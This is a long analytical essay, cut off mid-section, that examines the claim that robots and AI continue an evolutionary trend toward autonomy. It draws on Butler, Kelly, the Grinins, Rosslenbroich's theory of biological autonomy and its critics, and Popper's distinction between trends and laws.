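# Do robots and AI continue an evolutionary trend toward greater autonomy?

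## What is claimed, and what does "autonomy" mean?

The idea that machines are a further stage of evolution is almost as old as the theory of evolution by natural selection. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and by 1863 a New Zealand newspaper had printed a letter predicting that machines would succeed mankind as the dominant form of life. Economists, novelists, roboticists and technology writers have since restated the idea. In one version, organisms came to depend less and less on their surroundings over the history of life, and robots and artificial intelligence (AI) will continue that trend. Judging this version takes care because it combines claims about biology, technology and forecasting, and because people use the word "autonomy" for several different things.

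### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler (1835–1902), later a novelist, was running a sheep station in New Zealand's South Island when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*. The Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published it on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Butler compared the lever, which he took for the ancestor of every machine, with the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, and remarked that animals and plants had never changed nearly as fast. He suggested that machines formed a new kingdom of nature, following the animal kingdom as it had once followed the vegetable. In his view, people were building their own successors, because they were daily giving machines more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for machines what intellect had done for the human race.

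Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country that has destroyed its machinery. The chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do it. Its author claims that machines already do a good deal for themselves. Calculating engines never leave out a figure. A steam engine supplies itself with oil, signals what it needs to the people who tend it, and regulates its own strength through the governor, a device that reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. He particularly emphasizes feeding. A spade or a plough runs on food that a man or a horse has eaten, but a steam engine burns its own fuel, so many machines now have "stomachs of their own".

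The treatise's author says he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something else. He reasons that if conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and machines have come this far in the last thousand, another twenty million years should take machines a very long way. In the 1863 letter, Butler had already proposed that usefulness to man plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. The treatise's author adds a reason why people cannot simply stop improving machines. Animals improve by struggling with one another, and since machines cannot struggle, people do it for them, because anyone who neglects the better machine falls behind his competitors. Each round of improvement also deepens human dependence. He estimates that mankind would be extinct in six weeks without machines and all knowledge of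 how to make them. He complains that many people seem ready to give in. They say that the change will come in small steps and without a battle, and that most of mankind will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money. He rejects this view and calls for the destruction of every mechanical improvement of the last three hundred years.

An obvious objection is that machines cannot reproduce. Butler's author replies that red clover sets no seed unless the humble bee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way. Someone might still object that machines do not make their own kind, since whatever makes a thimble is not a thimble. Butler's author points out that most ants and bees never breed, and compares a steam engine to a city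 where each part has its own specialised breeders.

Butler's clover example shows that a thing can have a reproductive system while depending on another species to work it. It does not show that machines reproduce independently of human decisions. Clover needs bees to visit it, but a bee cannot consider whether there should be another generation of clover and decide against it. An engineer, a company or a government can do that with a machine. Butler's best reply is that if whoever gives up the better machine loses to a competitor who keeps it, people may have the power to refuse but seldom be able to use it in practice. That is an economic claim, which the clover example does not support.

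Butler may not have believed any of this. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it for fun. He said he had put it into the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make a bad argument plausible, and his concealed target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, a theological work of 1736. In an 1865 essay he had also argued nearly the opposite, presenting machines as additional limbs of the human body. *Erewhon* gives that view to a rival author, who calls man a "machinate mammal" and a train a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the nineteenth-century history of self-reproducing machines, commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it. Later writers have defended the machine theory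 in earnest, so it deserves an answer on its merits.

### Later forms of the claim

The idea spread quickly. In a talk around 1867, the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, imagined a learning machine that makes others like itself, with small accidental differences. The narrator of George Eliot's last book, published in 1879, foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. A century later, the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast and gave dates for it.

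Kevin Kelly, who helped launch the magazine *Wired*, gave the idea its best-known recent form. He uses the word "technium" for all technology taken as one connected system, and in *The Technium* he calls that system the seventh kingdom of life, after the six that biologists recognise. His evidence is that human minds play a shrinking part in it, since computers help design computers and most of the world's communication traffic passes between machines. On Radiolab (2010), however, he credited the whole network with only the "slimmest bit of autonomy", and explained that technology "wants" things in the way a plant wants light, as a tendency without thought. He also accepts Butler's difficulty, conceding in a passage that Next Nature (2008) reprinted as *Humans are the sex organs of technology* that technology cannot yet reproduce without our help.

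Leonid and Anton Grinin (2019), in *Technological Dimension of Big History and the Cybernetic Revolution*, reach a similar view through Big History, a field that treats cosmic, biological and human history as one sequence. They divide technological history by three "production revolutions": the agrarian, the industrial, and a "cybernetic" one that began around 1950. They expect the cybernetic revolution to enter its final phase in the 2030s, probably beginning in medicine, and to run until the 2070s, with the spread of self-regulating systems as its main trend. They trace self-regulation back to the first stars. They write that in the chemistry that preceded life, systems held off disorder by forming protective shells that reduced direct contact with the environment, and that the cell became the main self-regulating living system. They place organisms and human societies next, followed by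 self-driving cars, satellites and artificial hearts.

### The argument in steps

Set out as a list, the trend version of the claim runs as follows.

1. Life's history shows rising autonomy.
2. What produced the rise still operates.
3. Machines belong to the same series as living things.
4. So machines will grow more autonomous.

Premise 1 is a claim about the fossil record and living species. The Grinins assume something like it, and the biologist Bernd Rosslenbroich has built a theory of evolution around it. Butler hardly needs it, since he argues from how fast machines improve and gives no special importance to the independence of animals.

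Different writers name different causes, which is a problem for premise 2. Butler attributes the advance of machines to people's choices and the competition between them. Kelly appeals to a universe that organises itself, and Grinin and Grinin appeal to general rules of evolution, such as the assembly of new things out of ready-made blocks. If natural selection raised autonomy among animals and customers raise it among machines, these are two separate trends, and the first gives no reason to expect the second to continue.

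That affects how to read "the same series" in premise 3. Machines resemble animals in some respects but do not descend from them. A shared cause would support a forecast, but resemblance alone does not. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, yet nobody can predict how many passengers the next airliner will carry from the history of bird wings. The rival author in Butler's *Erewhon* rejects the premise altogether. He argues that machines are detached human limbs, so they belong to no series of their own, and their improvement is part of the history of the animal that uses them.

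People also draw conclusions of very different strength from the same premises. The weak conclusion is that machines will need less supervision, and the strong one is that they will govern and reproduce themselves. The weak conclusion doesn't require any biology, since buyers' preference for appliances they don't have to watch is reason enough to hold it. The strong conclusion needs much more support, and Butler wavers over it. In his 1863 letter he says that the breeding of machines will stay "always in our hands", but a few sentences later he allows that machines may ultimately develop reproductive organs, because people have an interest in giving them some.

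The supremacy Butler predicts consists largely of human dependence on machines, which is different from machine autonomy. A city may collapse without its water pumps, but that doesn't make the pumps any better at running themselves. The dependence can also be mutual, as Butler acknowledges when he describes humans and machines as inseparable. So however much evidence there is that people cannot do without their machines, it does not support the strong conclusion.

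### Four senses of autonomy

Biologists who speak of autonomy in evolution mostly mean *organismal autonomy*, a living system's capacity to maintain and regulate itself so that its surroundings affect it less directly. For example, a bacterium keeps its internal chemistry steady behind a membrane that it continually rebuilds. The closest simple machine is a thermostat, but the resemblance is weak because a thermostat regulates the room's temperature rather than its own and does nothing to maintain its own parts.

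Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean *operational autonomy*, which is how long, and over how wide a range of tasks, a machine works without human intervention. A robot vacuum cleans a floor, returns to its dock to recharge and starts again the next day, until somebody has to empty it or free it from a cable. A sheepdog that gathers a flock out of the shepherd's sight is a fair parallel among animals. A thermostat may run for ten years at a single task, while a coding agent, an AI program that writes, runs and corrects software on instruction, does far more kinds of work but in much shorter stretches. Which of the two is more autonomous depends on how one weighs duration against range.

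*Goal autonomy* is a system's capacity to set or change its own aims instead of serving aims given to it. A dog that drops a stick to chase a hare has it to some degree. A coding agent that decides to write a test before fixing a bug does not show goal autonomy by doing so, because it is choosing a step towards someone else's goal. It would show goal autonomy if it abandoned the assignment for a project of its own. The boundary is not sharp, since breeding shaped the dog's taste for chasing and training shaped the agent's habits, and someone could count either as an aim given from outside. Butler's Erewhonian writer observes that a train driver seems free where the engine is not, yet the driver stops only where other people have told him to, and he obeys them because they supply him with food and warmth. The writer concludes that human and machine lives differ in degree rather than kind.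 Differences of degree can still be very large, and a definition can be useful without settling the question of free will.

*Reproductive autonomy* is the capacity of a system to get itself copied without anyone's permission. A biological virus has it, although it relies on the copying machinery of the cell it infects. A computer virus also has it, because it spreads copies of itself from one computer to the next. A robot vacuum has none, because its manufacturer decides how many to make. Biologists commonly use control of reproduction to tell domesticated animals from wild ones, as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, their critique of evolutionary arguments about AI. By that test, a pedigree dog is fully domesticated, while most house cats are only partly domesticated because they choose their own mates.

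An organism can have some of these capacities without the others. A virus spreads without permission but can barely be said to maintain itself. A pedigree dog stays warm in the snow and pursues hares on its own initiative, but does not control whether it breeds. Kelly noticed the same thing among machines. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he lists the signs of autonomy as self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, control of one's own goals, and self-improvement. He grants that no technology shows all of them, giving the examples of drones, which steer themselves for hours but do not repair themselves, and communication networks, which can repair themselves but do not reproduce. Yet he counts a system as autonomous if it shows any one of the signs. That test is so easy to pass that it is not hard to find autonomy rising somewhere in technology, and finding it gives little guidance about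 which sign will appear next.

The numbered argument fails if the meaning of "autonomy" changes partway through. Suppose premise 1 rests on mammals holding a steadier body temperature than lizards, and the conclusion says robots will one day copy themselves without permission. The conclusion clearly doesn't follow, but it can seem to when both statements use only the word "autonomous". Careful writers can make this mistake too. Grinin and Grinin define self-regulation as a system's ability to preserve its stability and basic parameters in a changing environment, which is close to organismal autonomy. Their examples include navigation devices that plan a driver's route and ventilators that keep patients breathing. But a navigation device does not preserve itself by planning a route, and a ventilator steadies the patient's breathing, not its own condition. Both are examples of operational autonomy,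 so the meaning has changed between the definition and the examples.

Using one sense of autonomy throughout removes the fallacy but makes the premises harder to support. Operational autonomy could not have increased, because wild organisms have worked without human intervention since life began. Reproductive autonomy fits premise 1 little better, since the earliest cells already copied themselves on their own and some of their descendants, such as worker bees, have largely stopped breeding. Goal autonomy may well have increased between bacteria and dogs, though it would be difficult to measure in extinct animals. Biologists can most readily test premise 1 for organismal autonomy, but premise 3 then becomes hard to defend, because thermostats, vacuums and coding agents do very little to maintain themselves.

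A defender of the argument can reconnect these senses of autonomy by arguing that one leads to the next. A machine that is to run unattended for years needs some ability to repair itself, and for that it needs energy and spare parts. A machine that can obtain energy and make parts is some way towards making another machine. Kelly has something similar in mind when he says that his signs share the emergence of a "self". The suggestion is reasonable, but it is an additional empirical claim and needs its own evidence. There are known ways around each step. Engineers keep satellites working for years with durable parts and spare circuits, without giving them the means to rebuild themselves. Breeders control the reproduction of pedigree dogs without taking away the dogs' ability to regulate their own bodies.

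### Selection without an aim

All these arguments rely on evolution. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population must differ from one another, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affect survival and reproduction. Boudry and Friederich adopt these conditions as their starting point, and Dan Hendrycks has used them to argue that natural selection will act on advanced AI. Any population that meets all three conditions will change, whether it consists of finches, computer programs or anything else.

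In 1860 the botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, gave an early illustration using boats, in a passage that *Babbage Meets Darwin* reproduces. An owner fits a new rudder or rig to an old boat, which supplies variation. People keep the best boats for each use and let the others rot, which supplies differences in survival. Only inheritance is missing, so Gray imagines it. "If boats could engender", he writes, the improvements would pass down the line as they do among cattle. Marshall's imaginary machine of 1867 meets the conditions without anyone choosing which machines survive. It builds its own offspring, the offspring vary by accident, and those that find fuel most easily last longest.

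Lewontin's conditions do not specify a direction for evolution. If one bacterium in a hundred carries a variant that leaves 10 per cent more descendants in each generation than the ordinary type, half the population carries the variant after about 48 generations, and 99 per cent does after about 96. This calculation uses only the starting share and the ratio between the two rates of reproduction, not complexity, intelligence or independence. If the variant is a thicker protective wall, it spreads while the benefit of protection outweighs the burden of the extra food the wall requires. If food runs short and the balance reverses, the variant declines by the same arithmetic. Cave fish have lost working eyes by evolution, and tapeworms, which absorb what their hosts digest, have lost their guts. A tapeworm is well adapted but, in the organismal sense, less autonomous than its free-living ancestors.

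Selection can therefore raise autonomy over a long period without any inherent tendency to do so, and can lower it just as readily when circumstances change. But Boudry and Friederich point out that Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who or what does the selecting, so a breeder with a plan satisfies them as well as a drought does. When people choose among machines, the process may well have a direction, set by what those people want.

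Boudry and Friederich charge that many early predictions about evolving machines, and some recent ones, rested on teleology, the explanation of a process by the end towards which it supposedly moves. The people who made these predictions believed that natural selection drives life towards greater perfection, meaning more complexity and intelligence, and concluded that machines were bound to be the next stage. The charge is serious because, if selection has no destination, nothing in the history of life guarantees that there will be a next stage or that it would be more autonomous.

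It fits some modern writing well. Joseph Reagle's review of Kelly's book describes the technium as a system that seeks its own inherent level of organisation and advancement. The review also notes that Kelly concedes his belief in inherent progress in biological evolution, on which the theory depends, is unorthodox. *Machine Evolution*, a recent article in Humanist Perspectives, infers from a three-stage scheme of tools, machines and automation that the path of technological evolution is "aimed at automation", but the order of the stages cannot show that anything was aimed at the last one.

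Butler is a harder case. Boudry and Friederich quote him just before they make the charge, but don't explicitly apply it to him. Parts of the 1863 letter support the charge. He asks what the "end of this mighty movement" is to be, ranks minerals, plants, animals and machines in ascending order, and declares that no truly philosophic mind can doubt the machines' eventual supremacy. But his account of how machines change doesn't require a destination. People keep the useful machines and discard the rest, and rivals punish anyone slow to follow. He notices that watches were getting smaller and that machines keep useless remnants of earlier designs, such as the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, once a foot for the pipe to stand on. His Erewhonian author even asks how many emergencies an oyster is adapted to, and answers that it is adapted to as many as are likely to happen to it, "and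 no more", which is incompatible with a belief that evolution drives upward. Butler's argument becomes teleological only at the end, when he goes from the fact that people were improving machines very quickly to certainty about who will finally rule.

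## Does the history of life show a trend toward greater autonomy?

Bernd Rosslenbroich, a biologist at Witten/Herdecke University in Germany, has made the most systematic case that the history of life shows a trend toward greater autonomy. In *The theory of increasing autonomy in evolution* (2009), he proposed that the great innovations in animal evolution all made animals less exposed to their surroundings and better able to regulate themselves. He developed the proposal at length in a book, *On the Origin of Autonomy* (2014), with chapters on early cells, body fluids, reproduction, movement and brains. He uses "autonomy" to mean organismal autonomy, although he stretches it to cover flexible behaviour.

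*The Concept of Biological Autonomy*, the third chapter of Rosslenbroich (2014), lists more than thirty earlier authors who observed a trend toward greater autonomy, starting with the philosopher Herbert Spencer in 1864. The best known is the biologist Julian Huxley, who defined evolutionary progress as increasing control over the environment and independence from it. Biologists at a workshop reported in 1986 thought it obvious that autonomy had increased among both animals and plants, but they admitted that nobody had properly defined or studied such patterns. Rosslenbroich set out to define and study them.

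### Relative independence

He defines increasing autonomy as an evolutionary shift in the relation between organism and environment, in which the environment's direct influence gradually declines and the organism's internal functions become more stable and more flexible. A thicker shell or a pair of wings mainly changes how an animal deals with its surroundings, while a kidney that keeps the blood's salt content steady mainly changes how the body works internally. Such a kidney also lets the animal live in more places.

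This autonomy is always relative. The biologist Francisco Ayala objected in 1974 that no organism can be wholly independent of its environment, and Rosslenbroich agrees. A cell membrane separates the cell from the surrounding water, but it must let food in and waste out or the cell will die. How directly outside conditions act on an organism can change, however. When the air cools by ten degrees, a lizard's body cools too unless the lizard finds a warm spot, while a mouse keeps its body at nearly the same temperature by burning more food. The mouse is more autonomous than the lizard with respect to temperature, but it depends more on regular food.

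Every living thing, even a bacterium, has some autonomy in this sense. A candle flame keeps its shape for a while, but it does not build the conditions that sustain it, so Rosslenbroich does not count it. His theory concerns the differences of degree above this minimum, and he names five features that can produce them:

- separation from the environment, by means of membranes, shells, skin, hair or feathers;
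- homeostasis, the ability to hold internal conditions such as temperature or blood chemistry steady;
- internalization, the shift of a structure or function from the outside of the body to the inside;
- larger body size;
- flexibility, both in the body's chemistry and in movement and behaviour.

He calls these a set of resources. A lineage may use one or several, and he allows that the list may be incomplete.

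Body size is on the list because a larger body of the same shape has less surface for its volume, which slows the effect of outside changes on its interior. A sphere of radius r has 3/r units of surface per unit of volume (4πr² divided by 4πr³/3). A round bacterium with a radius of 0.5 micrometres therefore has 6 square micrometres of surface per cubic micrometre of contents. A cell with a radius of 10 micrometres, a usual size for an animal cell, has 0.3, or one-twentieth as much. If salt leaks equally easily through each patch of membrane in both cells, the larger cell's interior takes twenty times as long to adjust to a change outside. Suppose the salt level in the water suddenly rises and the bacterium's interior makes up 63 per cent of the difference within a minute. The larger cell's interior makes up only about 5 per cent in that time. A short disturbance ends before it has much effect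 on the larger cell, and a longer one leaves the cell time to respond. Rosslenbroich compares the effect to inertia, and adds that a larger body has more room for stored energy and for the organs that do the regulating.

The same geometry also restricts supply, however. Food that enters through the membrane reaches the larger cell at one-twentieth of the rate per unit of volume, so a large cell needs better transport than a small one. Slowness alone is also not regulation, since a boulder warms up more slowly than a pebble but doesn't regulate its temperature. Size reduces the direct influence of the environment, but it contributes to regulation, the other half of Rosslenbroich's definition, only if the organism uses the time it gains.

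### From the first cells to play

The main novelty of the bacterial cell is its separation from its surroundings. The membrane encloses a space in which the cell keeps its genes, holds energy-rich compounds stable and releases their energy in small amounts. But bacteria are still very exposed. They have a large surface area for their volume, digest food outside their bodies by secreting enzymes, and pick up genes from one another, a form of horizontal inheritance.

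Size and internalization changed most with the eukaryotic cell, the larger, nucleated kind that makes up animals, plants and fungi. Digestion moved inside the cell, and the biochemist Christian de Duve, whom Rosslenbroich quotes, thought this change drove the whole transition, because a cell that can swallow its food no longer has to live surrounded by it and can go hunting. Respiration also moved inside, into compartments called mitochondria that descend from engulfed bacteria. The nucleus enclosed the genes, and the exchange of genes between individuals became much rarer. An internal skeleton allowed stronger movement, so that some single-celled algae now migrate many metres up and down in lakes. None of this made eukaryotes better adapted than bacteria. In *Evolution as a Movement Toward Autonomy*, a sympathetic review of the book, Holdrege (2014) points out that both kinds of cell thrive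 and describes them as having two different ways of living.

Multicellular animals extended homeostasis to the space between their cells. The cells secrete a shared material around themselves and form sheets of tissue that close it off from the outside, so most cells live in surroundings made by other cells of the same animal. Sponges do this only in part, because seawater still flows through their bodies and brings their cells food and oxygen. In vertebrates, blood carries nutrients and oxygen through closed vessels, and the surfaces for breathing and digestion lie inside the body. Rosslenbroich stresses that multicellular life arose several times independently and that animal groups then used different combinations of features. Mussels and other bivalves evolved heavy shells. Arthropods, such as insects and crabs, combined a hard covering with jointed legs, and some began to run on land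 or fly.

Among vertebrates, the first fishlike forms had an elastic rod along the body with blocks of muscle on either side, which let them swim fast. Later vertebrates developed a backbone and limbs, which let them reach larger areas and respond to trouble in more ways. On land, reptiles developed a water-resistant skin and an egg that encloses the embryo in its own fluid, so they no longer needed water to breed. In most mammals, the embryo came to develop inside the mother's body. Live birth also shows how scattered the pattern is. As Holdrege notes, many fishes and reptiles bear live young too, and some fish have structures like a placenta.

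The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, and Theodosius Dobzhansky and his co-authors, objected that animals that moved to land had exchanged dependence on water for dependence on land, with no overall gain in independence. Rosslenbroich replies that a land animal carries its own "pond" with it. Its cells still live in fluid, which its circulation and kidneys maintain in air that would kill an unprotected cell. This is a good answer for the cells but a weaker one for the whole animal, which must find water to drink and would usually die if returned to the sea. Whether autonomy has risen depends on whether it is measured by the conditions an animal can buffer itself against or by the conditions it needs.

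Birds and mammals then evolved the ability to heat their bodies from within. A reptile can sprint, but at high effort most of its energy comes from chemical processes that work without oxygen, so it tires quickly and recovers slowly. Birds and mammals can sustain much higher activity at almost any hour, whether or not the sun is out. According to Rosslenbroich, the change also involved larger lung surfaces, a complete wall between the heart's two main pumping chambers, a better blood supply to the heart muscle, insulation, and a digestive system able to fuel it all. He concedes that this arrangement requires a great deal of food and that one could call it just a change from one way of life to another. He argues that the gain in flexibility outweighs the loss, but he measures neither. A shrew can starve within a day, while a python can go for months without a meal, so whether the change benefits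 an animal would depend on how often it can find food.

Flexibility becomes the leading feature in animals with nervous systems. Such an animal processes a signal before it reacts, so the reaction depends partly on the animal's own state. In lampreys and their relatives, the spinal cord produces the rhythm of swimming with little control from the brain, and the swimming is rather monotonous. In many later vertebrates, separate circuits control separate parts of the body, and the forebrain can combine their movements in new ways. Learning lets an individual change its behaviour through experience. Play, which occurs in most mammals and some birds, adds still more flexibility. A playing animal tries out and recombines movements that it does not need at that moment for feeding or escape, and sometimes it invents new ones. Rosslenbroich regards play as a consequence of growing autonomy. He also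 reports that researchers who study animal behaviour disagree about whether some animals are more capable than others or only adapted differently.

### Where autonomy falls

Rosslenbroich says that autonomy has increased in many lineages, independently and in different forms, but he denies that there is a general, continuous trend. He describes increasing autonomy as a recurring pattern in the results of evolution, not a driving force, and leaves its causes open.

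Rosslenbroich distinguishes a trend toward greater autonomy from the older idea of evolutionary progress. In his analysis, that idea combined the claims that evolution produces higher organisms, that these are better than lower ones, that they follow one another in a single line, that an inner force drives the process, and that it ends in some kind of perfection. Darwin rejected the single line, the inner force and the goal, but still expected natural selection to produce general advancement by accumulating improvements. Rosslenbroich objects that if improvements accumulated in this way, the most advanced organisms ought to be the best at surviving, yet bacteria have survived for far longer than vertebrates. Greater autonomy therefore does not mean greater fitness. Because the pattern he describes has no goal, it avoids the charge of teleology that Boudry and Friederich bring against early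 predictions about machines, but he also cannot say that an increase in autonomy was bound to happen.

Autonomy can also decrease. In the 2009 paper, Rosslenbroich names parasites as a likely case, because a parasite relies on the regulation of its host's body and can lose some of its own. Tapeworms, which have no gut, fit this description. A harmful parasite may also reduce its host's autonomy. Another likely case is the extreme specialist, which is so well adapted to one environment that it can no longer cope with others. A koala keeps a steady body temperature, as other mammals do, but it eats little except eucalyptus leaves and cannot live where the trees do not grow.

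Obligate symbionts, organisms that cannot live without their partners, are a third group. The bacteria that became mitochondria are the extreme example, since their descendants cannot survive outside the cell. In these cases Rosslenbroich thinks the partners lose autonomy but the combination gains it, as in a bee colony, which can hold its temperature steady in a way a single bee cannot.

Flightless birds are harder to judge. An ostrich cannot fly, but it is an excellent runner, and a penguin uses its wings to dive. Rosslenbroich leaves open whether these birds reduced their autonomy or exchanged one form of it for another. He sees a similar conflict in the large dinosaurs, whose bulk may have kept them warm but slowed them down. Even in the human line, distant ancestors lost the ability most mammals have to make their own vitamin C, so people have to get it from food.

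He presents these losses as cases that further research would presumably find, and asks whether such lineages have an evolutionary future or are "side lines". Calling them side lines assumes that the main trend is toward greater autonomy, which is the claim in question. Parasitism, for example, has evolved in many animal groups. The evidence for increases in autonomy fills most of a book, but decreases get only a few paragraphs of questions. Until someone surveys both with the same care, nobody can say which is more common.

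### The problem of a single scale

The book's reviewers did not dispute its physiology. Daniel McShea, a leading authority on large-scale evolutionary trends, praised the evidence in *Bernd Rosslenbroich* (2015), a review in *Biology & Philosophy*, and the publisher's page for *On the Origin of Autonomy* quotes him calling the depth of its treatment "remarkable". He had left autonomy out of a 1998 survey of the trends then under discussion, but in 2011 he and Carl Simpson thought the idea worth pursuing. They also found that Huxley's version of it confused independence from the surroundings with control over them. An eggshell makes an embryo more independent of its surroundings, whereas a beaver controls its surroundings by building a dam. Rosslenbroich accepts the point and concludes that independence and control each need a definition. Yet his 2009 paper had treated beaver dams, ant nests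 and termite mounds as further ways animals make themselves autonomous, so his own account does not fully separate the two.

In his essay review *Biological Autonomy*, Argyris Arnellos (2015) approved of the book's emphasis on the organism as the subject of evolution instead of its object. But he argued that the theory needs a more exact concept of autonomy, and he discussed six problems in operationalizing the present one, or making it something biologists can apply to actual cases. In the subtitle, he asked whether a concept that is both "universal and gradable" can meet that need. This is difficult because the concept has to fit both a bacterium and a dolphin while also allowing a biologist to say which of two organisms has more autonomy.

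Rosslenbroich gives no way to weigh the five features of autonomy against one another. A mussel is better separated from the water than a squid, but the squid is far more mobile, and without such a weighting a biologist cannot say which is more autonomous. Two organisms can be safely ranked only when one is ahead on every feature. If the features varied independently and there were no ties, this would be true of one pair in sixteen, because each organism would have a 1/32 chance of leading on all five and either could be the leader. In reality some of the features go together, since large animals are more likely to regulate their internal conditions. The true share is therefore probably higher, but many pairs would still be impossible to rank.

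A single scale is possible if it leaves out some of the features. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, proposed counting how many goal-directed control loops an organism has nested inside one another. A control loop compares a condition with a target and acts on the difference. On this scale autonomy rises in five steps: homeostasis, systems that link perception to action, systems that select among actions, cognitive systems, and a memory that supports a model of the self, with which the organism can anticipate the consequences of its actions. This is much closer to a measurement. But a thicker shell or a larger body adds no control loop by itself, so a rise on Farnsworth's scale would confirm only part of Rosslenbroich's theory, mainly the part about regulation and brains.

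*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024), a later work, also uses steps. It distinguishes several levels of agency, meaning an organism's intrinsic activity. The levels run from the basic life processes that all organisms share to directed behaviour and then to more flexible forms of it. These levels make it easier to place an animal, but they do not provide a way to weigh a gain in behaviour against a loss in some other feature.

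### The choice of features and animals

A list drawn up after the results are known can also produce a trend by itself. Rosslenbroich, for example, discusses a theory that early cells replaced a rigid wall with a softer, more flexible surface. A rigid wall separates the cell from its environment and a soft surface lets it move, so by his definition both contribute to autonomy. He sees this as a conflict that evolution often has to balance. But if stiffening and softening can both count as gains, a biologist looking for a gain will nearly always find one.

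The list leaves out the ability to make one's own nutrients, which is surely a kind of independence from the environment. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can build all twenty standard amino acids from sugar and simple salts, while humans have to get nine of them from food. Green plants make their own sugar from air, water and light, and no animal does so without help from another organism. By this measure, animals are among the least autonomous living things, and autonomy mostly decreases from bacteria to mammals. Rosslenbroich could reply that animals make up for this by going out to find food, which is true and would count as flexibility. But then the conclusion depends on how much weight flexibility gets, and the theory has no rule for that.

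Rosslenbroich has described the status of his idea in two ways. In the conference abstract *Autonomy and the evolution of systems*, he called it a model that researchers can test empirically. In his 2014 book, he presents it as a general perspective on the major transitions, not a specific model whose predictions one could test against rival models. The two statements are compatible if the tests apply to single claims, such as whether mammals regulate their temperature better than their reptilian ancestors did. A test of the general pattern would be harder to design, because biologists would have to decide beforehand which features to measure and how to weight them, choose lineages without regard to whether they fit the pattern, and count decreases in autonomy as carefully as increases.

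A related worry is that the trend appears only because we look at the lineages that lead to us. Rosslenbroich criticises Huxley on this point for concentrating on the vertebrate line that leads to birds, mammals and humans. He defends his own account by arguing that groups not closely related to vertebrates have developed their own kinds of independence since the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. He cites the mobility of arthropods and the flexible behaviour of the octopus, and says in the book that humans are not the most autonomous organisms on Earth.

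That defence answers the charge that only our own line shows an increase. But the sample is still biased, because insects and octopuses are also active animals with well-developed nervous systems. Holdrege notes that the book does not deal with plants at all, and its survey of the evidence ends with chapters on brains and human evolution. A later restatement for medical readers, *The Significance of an Enhanced Concept of the Organism for Medicine*, also credits humans with "a special level" of autonomy. Humans may well deserve that description, but a theory that starts with cells and ends with people needs especially careful checking against all the lineages that evolved in other directions.

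The strongest defensible version of Premise 1 is therefore that several features of organismal autonomy increased in a number of animal lineages, often independently and especially at a few major transitions. The most self-regulating and flexible animals alive today also surpass anything that existed when all life was single-celled. This does not establish whether the average organism has become more autonomous, or why the upper end of the range rose. Something may have favoured increases across lineages, or the rise may have occurred only because life began near the minimum and had little room to spread in any other direction. Bacteria are still close to that minimum and are still among the most abundant organisms on Earth.

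## When does a past trend support a forecast?

Suppose autonomy rose over the history of life. Whether this is a reason to expect more autonomy in animals or machines depends on what caused the rise and whether that cause still operates.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper criticized the belief that history follows laws of development from which people can foretell the future. He called this belief "historicism" and counted Marx among those who held it. In his view, historicists confuse laws with trends. A law states what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one period of history. In a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints, he describes a thread that can carry one pound and breaks under two. The law covers every thread of that kind, so anyone who knows the weight can predict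 the break. Suppose instead that someone has hung a slightly heavier weight on a thread every day for a week. This trend supports a prediction of a heavier weight tomorrow only if the person is going to continue.

Popper accepted that trends exist and that some have explanations, but he held that an explained trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. For example, Marx had described a trend towards accumulating means of production, such as factories and machinery, and Popper argued that nobody should expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He recommended trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear, which he thought historicists could not do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he named technical progress among the trends that had inspired historicism.

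He reasoned the same way about evolution. Life on Earth has only one history, and he compared studying it to watching a single caterpillar. Even careful observations would not help anyone predict that the caterpillar would turn into a butterfly.

Popper also made an argument that applies especially to technology. New knowledge changes history, and nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow, so he concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the part of history that depends on new discoveries. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive.

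According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had failed to rule out laws of social development, and that Marx had not confused trends with laws in the way Popper claimed. The argument about knowledge also leaves room for some forecasts, because the pace of improvement can be steady even when the content of discoveries is unpredictable. Nobody in 1970 could have described the computer chips of 2000, but engineers predicted fairly well how fast chips would improve. A steady pace is itself a trend, though, so we still have to ask what keeps it going.

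### A rise with nothing pushing it

Biologists are better placed than someone with a single caterpillar, because they can compare millions of lineages within life's one history. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1941–2002) used this variety to argue that the best-known trend, the rise in complexity, did not require anything pushing lineages toward greater complexity. He compared it to a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall. Because the drunkard cannot pass through the wall, he is likely to end up farther from it over time.

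Suppose a thousand lineages all start at zero on some scale. At each step, every lineage moves one unit up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. After 100 steps the mean is about 8, and after 10,000 steps it is about 80. (After n steps the mean is about √(2n/π), because the floor at zero has the same effect as making negative values positive.) After 10,000 steps, the highest of the thousand lineages will usually be above 300. This is called a passive trend, because the mean and the maximum both rise even though any lineage above zero is as likely to move down as up.

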